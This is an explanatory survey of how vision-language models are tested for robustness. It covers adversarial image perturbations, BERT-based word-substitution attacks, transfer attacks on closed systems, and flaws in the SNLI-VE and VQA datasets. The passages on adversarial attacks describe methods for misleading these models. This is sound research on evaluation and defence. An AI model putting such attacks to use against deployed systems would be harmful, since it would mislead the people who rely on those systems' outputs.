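# Visual Entailment and Visual Question Answering as Tests of the Robustness of Vision-Language Models

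## What does it mean for a vision-language model to be robust?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that processes images and text together, or maps both into a common space where a program can compare them. Such a model is robust, roughly, if its answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, give an example of a failure. The model ALBEF receives a photograph and the sentence "a human playing guitar", and predicts "entailment", meaning that the photograph supports the sentence. The researchers then make a slight change to the photograph, computed to mislead the model, and the prediction changes to "contradiction". When they also replace "guitar" with "scoring", a change computed for the same purpose, the prediction returns to "entailment".

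The task in this example is visual entailment. It is based on a text-only task in which a model judges how a sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another sentence, the premise. In visual entailment, the premise is an image. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) explains that the correct label is entailment if the premise contains enough evidence to conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise does not show whether the hypothesis is true or false. Researchers who study robustness usually use this task, visual question answering (VQA), or image-text retrieval, in which a model searches a collection for the caption that matches an image or the image that matches a caption.

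| Task | Input | Output | Usual dataset | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entailment | An image and a sentence | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | SNLI-VE | Accuracy |
| Visual question answering | An image and a question | An answer, usually short | VQA v2 | VQA accuracy (agreement with human answers) |
| Image-text retrieval | An image or a caption, and a collection to search | A ranked list of matches | Flickr30K, MSCOCO | Recall at K (share of queries with a correct match in the first K results) |

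### How image and text meet

All the models in this literature start with encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image or a text into an embedding (a list of numbers). The models differ in what they do with the embeddings.

An aligned model only compares an image with a text. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to place matching pairs closer together than unrelated ones (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*). It outputs the similarity between two embeddings, which is enough for retrieval. But CLIP has no part that turns a pair into an entailment label, so Zhang and colleagues could use it only for retrieval.

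A fused model, such as ALBEF or the related TCL, adds a multimodal encoder that combines the image and text embeddings into a single joint embedding. For visual entailment, a final layer converts the joint embedding into a probability for each of the three labels, so a disturbance in the photograph must pass through the image encoder and then the multimodal encoder before it can change the predicted label. For retrieval, the same models first shortlist candidates by comparing the separate embeddings, much as CLIP does, and then rank the shortlist using the joint embedding of each pair.

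Generative models write their answer as free text. LLaVA, from 2023, connects CLIP's unmodified image encoder to Vicuna, a language model derived from Meta's Llama. A trained projection layer converts the image features into the form of word embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. For Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta instead inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model. The self-attention layers relate the words to one another, and the cross-attention layers relate them to the image. Fox and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 Vision was trained on about 6 billion image-text pairs in its first stage, compared with 595,000 for LLaVA. Because the models' training also differs, architecture is only one possible reason if one of them withstands an attack better.

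### Computed changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. People often cannot notice the change, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025). The idea is older than vision-language models. In a well-known case that Fox and colleagues reproduce, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after an imperceptible change.

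"Slightly" needs a number, and researchers supply it as a perturbation budget. Write x for the original image, δ for the change and ε for the limit. The usual budget for images is

‖δ‖∞ = max |δⱼ| ≤ ε,

where j runs over all the pixel values. No single value may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 2/255. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 118 and 122.

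With a budget in hand, robustness has an exact meaning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the loss L, a measure of how far a model's output lies from the right answer y, and ask for its largest value over the whole set S of allowed changes:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), for δ in S,

where θ stands for the model's parameters. They then average this worst case over the data. If the average is close to zero, no allowed change does much harm. The definition is always relative to S, so a model that is robust at 2/255 may well fail at 8/255. Some researchers turn the question round and look for the smallest δ that changes the output, which gives each image its own breaking point in place of a pass or fail at one chosen limit.

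A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and each can go up or down, so nobody can try every allowed change. Researchers search with gradients instead. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the output worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the budget back inside it, and repeats. Despite the name, PGD increases the loss in this use. Retrieval has no class label from which to compute such a loss, so for that task Zhang and colleagues search for changes that move the embedding away from its original position.

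PGD may miss the worst allowed change, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on a model's accuracy under that change. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget on each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated, far worse points could exist. They tested plain classifiers on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result is only suggestive for a model like ALBEF. A careless search raises the upper limit and makes the model look more robust than it is. Fox and colleagues list too few steps and a badly chosen step size among the standard ways to overrate a defence.

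### Word substitution

The same procedure does not work on text, because a word such as "guitar" cannot be changed by a small numerical amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Attacks on text instead replace tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the budget is the number of tokens they may replace. Zhang and colleagues allow one.

They use the method introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020). It ranks the words of a sentence by how much the model's score for the right answer drops when each is hidden. It then uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to suggest replacements that fit the context, and keeps one that misleads the model under test. When Li and colleagues changed the hypotheses in SNLI, a text-only entailment dataset, a classifier's accuracy fell from 89.4 to 7.4 percent. The hypotheses averaged eight words, and the attack changed about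 one word in each.

Such a drop is a failure of the model only if the changed sentence still means the same, and there is little evidence that it does. A word that fits the context can change the meaning. For example, "piano" fits "a human playing ..." as well as "guitar" does, and a model that then switches its answer to contradiction is right. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers single substitutions from four attacks and asked whether the meaning was preserved. For BERT-Attack, only 7 percent of the substitutions scored above "somewhat agree" when the crowdworkers could see the surrounding words. Attacks in their experiments often changed several words, and they counted an attack as valid only if every substitution was valid. On that basis, they estimated that between 96 and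 99 percent of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

Li and colleagues had reported the opposite from their own human judges. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the judges were asked, since someone comparing two long documents that differ in a few words will readily call them similar. Their own study used news items and Yelp reviews, and its estimate of 96 to 99 percent does not apply directly to a budget of one token, where errors cannot accumulate. The 7 percent for single substitutions is a closer guide, but it offers little reassurance. For example, "A human playing scoring" has no clear meaning and therefore no clearly correct label. Results from image changes are more reliable, since a photograph within 2/255 of the original still shows a person with a guitar.

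### Full access and transfer

PGD uses the gradient, which cannot be computed without the model's parameters. An attack computed with full access to the model under test is called a white-box attack. NIST acknowledges that this assumes a great deal about the attacker, but the assumption allows a system to be tested against the worst case. Outsiders cannot run a white-box attack on a commercial model whose developer keeps the parameters private. They can instead run a transfer attack, in which they compute the change on a model whose parameters they have, called the surrogate, and then try it on the commercial model.

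Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The best classifier of small photographs in the study by Mądry and colleagues kept 46 percent accuracy against white-box attacks and 64 percent against attacks without direct access to the model. Between vision-language models, the drop in attack strength can be much steeper. *Transform to Transfer* (2026), a paper on stronger transfer methods, includes a baseline in which PGD runs on ALBEF and the target models have to find the right caption for an image. The attack's success rate for the top-ranked caption is 93.74 percent on ALBEF itself, 24.30 percent on TCL and 10.67 percent on a version of CLIP.

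The 24.30 percent does not show that TCL is robust. In the same comparison, a method built for transfer, introduced in *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023), reaches 87.88 percent against the same TCL model from the same surrogate. A low transfer score may therefore only reflect a poor choice of surrogate or method, whereas a high one is evidence of weakness.

Attacks transfer more easily between models that share parts. Many generative models take over an existing image encoder, as LLaVA does with CLIP's, and anyone can download that encoder and compute a change to an image that misleads it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) does this by steering the encoder's embedding of an image toward a chosen target, and reports strong results on several open models. Closed systems can also be attacked. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that did not depend on access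 to the models' parameters, in which altered images misled Google's Bard in 22 percent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-4V in 45 percent. Both systems are long out of date.

### Two senses of robustness

Everything so far concerns adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to changes that someone computed to defeat it. The word also commonly means stability under the ordinary variation that comes with normal use, such as a rephrased question, a blurred photograph, or a different crop. This second kind of robustness depends on how often the model goes wrong across typical variations, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst case.

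A model can be robust to random noise but not to adversarial changes. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was considerably higher at the points PGD reached than at a random point within the same size limit. Random noise may thus leave a model's answers intact while a computed change of the same size overturns them.

Resistance to changes within a budget does not guarantee stability outside it. "What is the man playing?" and "Which instrument does the man have in his hands?" call for the same answer about the guitar photograph, yet they differ in far more than one word. Cropping a picture changes most of its pixel values by much more than 2/255. Real attackers also make changes this large. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers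 had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients. A test confined to tiny pixel changes would not have covered any of these attacks.

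## What does visual entailment test, and how sound is its dataset?

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, define the three labels of visual entailment in the notation of logic. Write i for the image, h for the hypothesis and ¬h for its denial, and read ⊨ as "contains enough evidence to conclude". The label is then

- entailment if i ⊨ h,
- contradiction if i ⊨ ¬h,
- neutral if neither i ⊨ h nor i ⊨ ¬h holds.

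For example, one photograph in the usual dataset shows a man cooking in his apartment with his cat. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) prints two of the hypotheses paired with it. "An Asian man is cooking" is entailment. "An Asian man is cooking dumplings" is neutral, because the picture clearly shows that he is cooking but not what he is cooking. If someone added the hypothesis "The man is asleep", it would be a contradiction.

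Xie and colleagues point out that the neutral label makes the task harder than answering yes or no. A model asked "Is the man cooking?" can pick whichever answer the picture makes more likely. For the claim about dumplings, both yes and no are wrong. The model has to take into account that the photograph would look much the same if the man were frying rice, and that failing to find dumplings does not show that there are none.

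The labels come from people's judgements, not from strict proof as the symbols suggest, and people treat the hypothesis as a description of the scene. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, the text-only dataset behind the visual one. The premise is "A person in a black wetsuit is surfing a small wave", the hypothesis is "A woman is trying to sleep on her bed", and the label is contradiction. Strictly, both sentences could be true at once, and they conflict only if they have to describe the same picture.

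### From captions to photographs

Xie and colleagues built the visual entailment dataset, SNLI-VE, from two existing datasets, SNLI and Flickr30K. For SNLI, crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the hypotheses in the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs. Most of the captions came from Flickr30K, a collection of 31,783 everyday photographs with five captions each, so Xie and colleagues could replace these captions with the photographs they described. They kept the hypotheses and labels, and left out pairs on which too few people had agreed.

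The visual entailment dataset splits its data into training, validation and test sets differently from SNLI. A photograph with five captions can appear in SNLI several times, and the original split would have put every validation and test photograph in the training set as well, so a model could have benefited from memorizing photographs. In the new split, each photograph belongs to only one set. The training set has 529,527 pairs with 29,783 photographs. The validation set has 17,858 pairs and the test set 17,901, with 1,000 photographs each.

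One strength of this design is that each photograph comes with about 18 hypotheses, spread across the three labels, so a model that looked only at the picture would have almost no basis for choosing a label. Another is that the hypotheses are somewhat longer and more varied than the questions in VQA v2, averaging 7.4 words against 6.1, with a maximum of 56 against 23. Xie and colleagues note that the deciding detail can come at the end of a sentence, as in a long description of a person in a blue shirt by the tree, which ends with what the person is playing.

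### What the captions left out

Replacing a caption with its photograph makes some labels wrong because the photograph shows more than the caption mentions. Xie and colleagues considered this risk in an earlier workshop paper, *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning* (2018). They reasoned that a photograph entails its own caption, so if the caption entails the hypothesis, the photograph does too. They recognized that the extra detail might change neutral and contradiction labels, but considered the effect tolerable.

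Under the strict definitions, the same argument would also apply to contradiction labels, since a photograph that entails a caption rules out whatever the caption rules out. The argument is weaker in practice because of pairs like the surfer and the sleeping woman, where a second person in the background could make the hypothesis true. It does not apply to neutral labels, which mean only that one short caption was not enough to determine whether the hypothesis was true. The photograph may well be enough.

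*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example, in which the caption is "A man and woman getting married" and the hypothesis is "A man and woman inside a church". The right label for that pair of sentences is neutral. But other captions of the same photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so anyone who sees the picture knows that the couple are not in a church.

Vu and colleagues made the first estimate of how often a label that is right for the caption is wrong for the photograph. They checked 527 pairs from SNLI's test set, 171 of them neutral, and found this error in 31 percent of the neutral pairs but only about 1 percent of the entailment and contradiction pairs. Do and colleagues checked 150 neutral pairs from SNLI-VE's test part and found that 30.6 percent were labeled wrongly. Given the sample sizes, both estimates for neutral pairs have a margin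 of error of about seven percentage points.

Xie and colleagues report in the dataset's notes that 20 of 217 pairs sampled from all three classes (9.2 percent) had wrong labels, and that most of the wrong labels were neutral. This agrees well with the other estimates. A third of the pairs are neutral, so if 31 percent of those are wrong, about 10 percent of all labels are wrong.

The 1 percent figure for the other two labels needs more caution than it usually gets, because it counts only labels that were right for the text but wrong for the photograph. Vu and colleagues had already set aside the pairs whose label was wrong for the text itself, which were 7 percent of the entailment pairs and 16 percent of the contradictions. Do and colleagues cite the 1 percent as the error rate for these two labels and give it as a reason for not re-annotating them. Some of the labels that were wrong for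 the text may fit the photograph. If none did, the total error would be nearly a fifth, about twice what Xie and colleagues found in their own sample. The true figure for entailment and contradiction probably lies in between, but the evidence is thin.

### Relabelling the neutral pairs

Do and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, this time with the photograph in view. Three people judged each pair. About 62 percent of the pairs stayed neutral, 21 percent became contradictions and 17 percent became entailments. Kayser and colleagues, including Do, later reported that 39 percent of the neutral labels had changed, and other researchers now cite them for that figure. It evidently comes from the 2020 re-annotation, because both papers describe the same procedure and give the same shares of each label after correction. Kayser and colleagues also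 checked a further sample by hand and found 38.6 percent of the neutral labels wrong, so the early estimates of about 31 percent may be somewhat low.

The new labels are better but still imperfect. Do and colleagues checked 150 of the relabelled pairs and disagreed with 18 of them, or 12 percent. They attributed six of these disagreements to crowdworker mistakes and twelve to pairs with no clear answer. Three of the researchers had each labelled the same 100 pairs to see how common such ambiguity is, and all three agreed on only 54. They disagreed over hypotheses about feelings ("sad woman"), taste ("the sign is ugly"), and vague amounts ("many people"). Relabelling cannot fix these pairs because they have no correct answer. The researchers removed pairs for which the three crowdworkers chose three different labels, but many ambiguous pairs remain.

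Several corrected versions now exist, and their names are easy to confuse. SNLI-VE-2.0 is the 2020 version with new labels for the neutral validation and test pairs. The name e-SNLI-VE refers to either of two versions, from 2020 and 2021, that add human-written explanations. The 2020 version did not change the training labels. For the 2021 version, Kayser and colleagues also filtered the training part automatically. They used a language model to compare each hypothesis with all five captions of the photograph, and discarded a neutral pair if the captions together strongly suggested entailment or contradiction. In their sample, this reduced the error rate among neutral training labels from 39 to 24 percent. When they tested the filter against the relabelled validation part, the error rate fell only from 39 to 30 percent.

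Other filters removed pairs whose explanations did not fit the photograph. One dropped entailment pairs whose hypothesis nearly repeated the caption, which were probably among the easier pairs. The 2021 version has 401,717 training, 14,339 validation and 14,740 test pairs, and only about a quarter of the test pairs are neutral. It is therefore a different test from SNLI-VE, with a different mix of pairs and better labels.

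Correcting the test labels barely changed the score of a model that Do and colleagues trained on the original training data. Its accuracy was 73.02 percent on the original test part and 73.18 percent on the corrected one, the latter averaged over the three labels because neutral had become rare. The similar scores do not make the wrong labels harmless. The correction altered roughly one test label in eight, so the model could have gone from right to wrong on many pairs and from wrong to right on about as many. The model had also learned from training data in which nearly a third of the neutral labels were wrong.

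As a simpler remedy, Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers who are very concerned about data quality drop the neutral pairs and use only entailment and contradiction. Some attack studies keep only the entailment pairs. Dropping the neutral pairs removes most of the known errors, but it also removes what distinguishes the task from a yes-or-no question.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

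Another problem is that a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Xie and colleagues trained a small network that received only the hypothesis, and it reached 66.71 percent accuracy on the test set. Guessing among the three equally common labels would give 33 percent. Their best model, EVE-Image, also received the photograph and reached 71.16 percent, an improvement of less than five percentage points. Another of their systems, which wrote a caption for the photograph and compared it with the hypothesis, reached 67.67 percent, barely better than the hypothesis-only network.

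A regularity in the text that lets a model guess the answer without using the image is called a language prior. This one probably comes from the way crowdworkers wrote the sentences. Workers inventing many false descriptions may keep returning to the same ideas, such as a person asleep. The word "sleeping" then points to contradiction whatever the photograph shows. Xie and colleagues knew of the problem from earlier research on SNLI. They decided not to rewrite the hypotheses and presented the 66.71 percent as a baseline that any serious model has to beat.

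That floor may be too low for later models, because a large language model could find clues in the hypotheses that the small 2019 network missed.

A language prior also distorts measurements of robustness. A model that relied entirely on the hypothesis would give the same answer however the image changed, so it would look perfectly robust in a test that attacked only the image, with two thirds of its answers correct.

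One way to reduce the effect is to test on pairs where the clues mislead. Vu and colleagues used a "hard" subset of SNLI's test set, made up of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Their own hypothesis-only model scored 68.49 percent on the full test set and 25.57 percent on this subset. The second score is below chance because the subset contains only pairs that such a model is likely to get wrong.

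They also tested whether a stronger model used the photographs. Given the caption, the photograph and the hypothesis, it scored 73.75 percent on the hard pairs. When they replaced every photograph with the most dissimilar one in the test set, accuracy fell only slightly, to 73.08 percent. The model had little need of the photograph, because it still had the correct caption, which was the text the labels were based on. Without the caption, it scored 41.49 percent, well above the hypothesis-only model's 25.57 percent, although the two models differ in more than the photograph. It still labelled 327 of the 1,135 contradictions as entailments, which is the worst kind of mistake on this task, since the photograph shows that the hypothesis is false.

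Researchers sometimes cite another system, CLOSE, as evidence that visual entailment does not need images. Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I Can't Believe There's No Images!*, trained it for the task on text alone. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef write that CLOSE performs about as well as a version trained with images "despite not using images". They take this as a hint that models can judge the pairs without relying much on visual information.

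CLOSE receives the photograph when it takes the test. It builds on CLIP, which gives a photograph and its caption similar embeddings, so it can train on caption embeddings and then use the photograph's embedding in the test. If it does well, then a model can learn from text how premises relate to hypotheses and apply this to pictures. But this is not evidence that a model can pass the test without seeing the photographs. The hypothesis-only network is much better evidence of that.

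### Accuracy since 2019

Accuracy on SNLI-VE rose quickly once researchers began training models on large collections of images and text before adapting them to the task. *Seeing Out of tHe bOx* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reports 84.95 percent for SOHO, against 78.28 percent for the earlier UNITER. Both are fused models, like ALBEF. The lead over the hypothesis-only network grew from under 5 percentage points to about 18, which suggests that these models use much more of the information in the photographs than EVE-Image did. The table lists the two datasets separately because their scores are not comparable.

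| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy (%) | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | Hypothesis-only network | 66.71 | Xie and colleagues |
| SNLI-VE | EVE-Image | 71.16 | Xie and colleagues |
| SNLI-VE | UNITER | 78.28 | Huang and colleagues |
| SNLI-VE | SOHO | 84.95 | Huang and colleagues |
| SNLI-VE | OFA | 91.2 | Pitta and colleagues, citing the OFA paper |
| e-SNLI-VE (2021) | e-UG | 79.5 | Kayser and colleagues |
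| e-SNLI-VE (2021) | OFA-X | 80.9 | Pitta and colleagues, citing the OFA-X paper |
| e-SNLI-VE (2021) | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, fine-tuned | 83.3 | Pitta and colleagues |

OFA's score of 91.2 percent is suspiciously high. If 39 percent of the neutral test labels are wrong, then about 13 percent of all test labels are wrong, and someone who judged every photograph correctly would score about 87 percent. Even with the lower estimate of 31 percent, that person would score only about 90 percent. A model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the labeling mistakes.

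This is quite possible, because the training set contains the same kind of mistakes. A model can learn to answer neutral when a hypothesis sounds like something a crowdworker wrote as "might be true", even if the photograph shows whether it is true. A model that received the original caption along with the photograph would predict the mistaken labels even more easily, since they are correct for the caption. Either way, gains beyond the high eighties on SNLI-VE are weak evidence that a model understands photographs better.

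### Llama 3.2 Vision with and without the photograph

Pitta and colleagues used e-SNLI-VE to test how much a generative model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, relies on the picture. In the zero-shot condition, the model received a definition of the three labels, a photograph and a hypothesis, but no worked examples. It labeled 44.5 percent of the pairs correctly. Always answering "contradiction", the most common label in the test set, would score 38.8 percent.

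The model's answers depended heavily on the order in which the instructions listed the labels. With the order entailment, contradiction, neutral, the model chose entailment for 57.1 percent of the pairs. With contradiction, neutral, entailment, it did so for 82.7 percent, and accuracy fell to 41.3 percent. Pitta and colleagues suspect that the label listed last has more influence on the model, as others have found for text-only models. Across all six possible orders, accuracy averaged 41.0 percent, and the model gave the same answer every time for only 7,106 pairs, slightly less than half. It gave two different answers for 6,647 pairs and all three for 964. If a pair counts as correct only when at least four of its six answers are right, accuracy drops to 33.7 percent. This is a failure of robustness to ordinary variation, since the order of the labels does not change what a photograph shows.

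To test how much the model relies on the picture, the researchers replaced every photograph with a black image. Accuracy fell from 44.5 to 36.0 percent with the first order of labels and from 41.3 to 36.9 percent with the second. They found these drops surprisingly small and concluded that the model makes only limited use of visual information. With randomly cropped photographs, accuracy was 34.4 percent with the first order, slightly lower than with black images, and 38.0 percent with the second.

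The small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems about how much the zero-shot model relies on photographs, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Even with the photographs, it was less than six percentage points more accurate than a program that always gives the same answer.

When shown black images, the model chose entailment for 84 percent of the pairs with the first order and 90 percent with the second. Those answers are wrong because a black image does not support hypotheses such as "2 basketball players" or "the man is inside washing dishes". Neutral would be a reasonable label, and so would contradiction if the hypothesis is read as a description of the picture. When asked to explain its answers, the model described two people in basketball jerseys and a person standing at a sink. Accuracy does not capture this failure well, since Pitta and colleagues scored the answers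 against the labels for the original photographs. A model that correctly answered neutral to every black image would have scored only 25.8 percent, ten points less than this model did.

Worked examples in the instructions helped only a little. With three examples, one for each label, the best accuracy was 48.7 percent, and it depended on putting a contradiction first. With six examples, accuracy fell to 36.5 percent at best, and the model answered neutral for more than 70 percent of the pairs. These numbers are tentative because the researchers tested one model and ran each experiment once, so a different random choice of examples could have produced different results. They also relied on the label the model wrote out, which may differ from the one it assigned the highest probability.

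Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, greatly improved the model's accuracy, which reached 83.3 percent after one pass through the training data. Neutral remained its weakest label. Pitta and colleagues adjusted only the language layers and left the vision layers unchanged, so the model evidently either had enough visual information for the task already or did not need much.

The study leaves open which of these is right, because the researchers did not report how the fine-tuned model does with black images. Since a small network got two thirds of SNLI-VE right from the hypotheses, part of the improvement may come from learning the same clues, and part from learning how annotators use the three labels. Pitta and colleagues call for research into what the model learns during fine-tuning. Repeating the black-image test on the fine-tuned model would be an obvious first step, since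 its accuracy is high enough for a large drop to be visible.

They also compared the model's explanations with human ones using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The fine-tuned model scored 0.892 out of 1. The zero-shot model's explanations were at least as close to the human ones with black images (0.871 for both label orders) as with the photographs (0.866 and 0.869, depending on the label order). One likely reason is that the model's explanations can repeat much of the hypothesis, as human explanations also do.

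BERTScore is a poor measure of explanation quality. Kayser and colleagues had people rate explanations from four earlier models, and on e-SNLI-VE the correlation between these ratings and BERTScore was only 0.189, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A high BERTScore is therefore no evidence that a model used the photograph.

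## What does visual question answering test, and can a model answer without looking?

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it in everyday language, and must answer the question. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the task in this open form and built a large dataset for it, now known as VQA v1. Their questions range from "How many bikes are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?". Depending on the question, a model may have to count, recognize an activity or apply common sense.

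The dataset uses 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from MSCOCO. For each photograph, three crowdworkers wrote one question each, for a total of 614,163 questions. They had to stump an imaginary smart robot that could already recognize objects, scenes and facial expressions, using questions that any person looking at the picture could easily answer. Ten other people then answered each question with a brief phrase. About 89 percent of the answers are a single word. About 38 percent of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and 12 percent have a number as the answer.

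### Scoring against ten people

Ten people rarely all choose the same word, so VQA accuracy gives partial credit. If n of the ten people gave the answer a, then

accuracy(a) = min(n / 3, 1).

An answer thus earns full credit if at least three people gave it. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case, writes numbers as digits, and removes articles and punctuation. Suppose ten people answered the question "What color is the plate?" as follows.

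| Model's answer | People who gave it | Score by the formula | Score averaged over groups of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| off-white | 3 | 100% | 90% |
| tan | 2 | 67% | 60% |
| beige | 1 | 33% | 30% |
| cream | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column follows the method that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues used to make machine scores comparable with human ones. The method leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. "Off-white" loses a vote in three of the ten rounds and scores two thirds in each, so its average falls to 90 percent.

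Under either version, two opposite answers can both earn full credit, as when six people say "yes" and four say "no". Even an apt answer earns nothing if nobody gave it, so "joyful" fails if everyone wrote "happy". This is one reason people who could see the photographs scored only 83.30 percent. They scored 95.77 percent on yes-or-no questions but 72.67 percent on questions that asked for something other than yes, no or a number.

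### Choosing from a list or writing freely

Many VQA models choose from a fixed list of frequent answers instead of writing their own, which turns the task into classification. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues used a list of 1,000 answers, which covered 82.67 percent of the answers people had given. The usual list for VQA v2 has 3,129. According to *VQA-E* (2018), these are the correct answers that appear more than eight times in the training set.

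The model gives every entry on the list a score between 0 and 1, and training moves these scores toward the credit each answer would earn. In the plate example, the target would be 1 for "white" and 0.67 for "tan". *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that these graded targets work significantly better than targets that mark each answer as right or wrong.

A fixed list of answers limits a model's score, because the model fails whenever the only right answer is too rare to be listed, such as the name on a shop sign. But the list also protects the model from losing credit over phrasing, since every entry is a wording that people often used. A generative model can write any answer, but it can lose credit over phrasing, because "the plate is white" does not match "white". According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), programs that score free text often standardize it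 first, using lower case, uniform numbers and simple string rules. These rules may still miss a correct answer inside a sentence. A gap of a few points between a generative model and one with a fixed list may therefore reflect wording more than vision.

### Guessing from the question

In VQA v1, a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" is the right answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" gives 87 percent accuracy without reading the rest of the question. This is partly because the crowdworkers saw the photograph while they wrote the questions. People seldom ask about a clock tower when the picture has none, and the answer to questions beginning "Is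 there a clock" is "yes" 98 percent of the time.

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues had already measured how well a model could answer without the image. Their best model scored 57.75 percent, and a version that received only the question scored 50.39 percent. The photographs added two percentage points on yes-or-no questions and 13 on questions that called for neither yes or no nor a number. People who had to answer without the photograph scored 40.81 percent. The question-only model did better, presumably because it had learned from the training data which answers the dataset favors.

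### VQA v2: a second photograph for each question

Goyal and colleagues tried to make guessing ineffective by finding a second photograph for every question. Crowdworkers saw the question, its answer, and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question for that photograph. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer both times, so it normally gets one of the two wrong.

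The result, VQA v2, is nearly twice the size of VQA v1, with about 443,000 training, 214,000 validation and 453,000 test items, each a question with an image. The balance is incomplete. For 22 percent of the original questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 photographs, for example because none showed a banana that was not yellow. For about 9 percent, the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

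When Goyal and colleagues tested models trained on VQA v1 on VQA v2, accuracy fell by six to seven percentage points. The largest losses were on yes-or-no questions, where MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, fell from 81.20 to 70.40 percent. Training on VQA v2 raised MCB's overall accuracy from 54.22 to 59.14 percent, but most of that gain came from having more data. With a balanced training set no larger than the old one, MCB reached 56.08 percent.

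The pairs also allow a stricter test than average accuracy. Another model, HieCoAtt, scored 54.57 percent after training on VQA v2, but it answered correctly for both photographs in only 17.7 percent of the pairs. In 49.4 percent, it gave the same answer for both photographs, despite a difference that people could see.

### VQA-CP: different answers in training and test

Even after balancing, the training and test parts of VQA v2 favor the same answers, so whatever regularities remain in the training part also help in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage with a test called VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". The test has a version for each of the two datasets.

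VQA-CP v2 redivides the existing training and validation questions by first grouping those with the same opening words and the same answer. For example, all questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group. Each group goes entirely into either the new training set or the new test set, so a model might learn in training that things are usually white or red and then be tested mostly on black ones. The dataset has about 438,000 training and 220,000 test questions. Unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain failures, because 99 percent of the content words in the test questions also occur in training questions.

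The table shows accuracy in percent for three models under both repairs. The last column comes from Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, and the others from Goyal and colleagues.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 | Trained and tested on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| The 2015 model, with images | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 | 19.73 |
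| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 | 36.33 |

Accuracy fell sharply for every model that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues tested. On yes-or-no questions, MCB reached only 41.01 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. It did worse than chance because it had learned the usual answer for each kind of question and kept giving that answer where it was wrong.

Still, MCB used the photographs. On VQA-CP v2, it scored about 20 percentage points higher than the question-only network, a larger lead than on VQA v2, while the 2015 model led by less than four points. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues suggest that more powerful visual processing, such as attention to particular parts of the image, protected the other models somewhat.

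### Is VQA-CP a fair test?

Researchers soon proposed methods that raised scores on VQA-CP. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue that many of these gains had little to do with using the image. For a given kind of question, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, so a method can raise its score by avoiding the common training answers.

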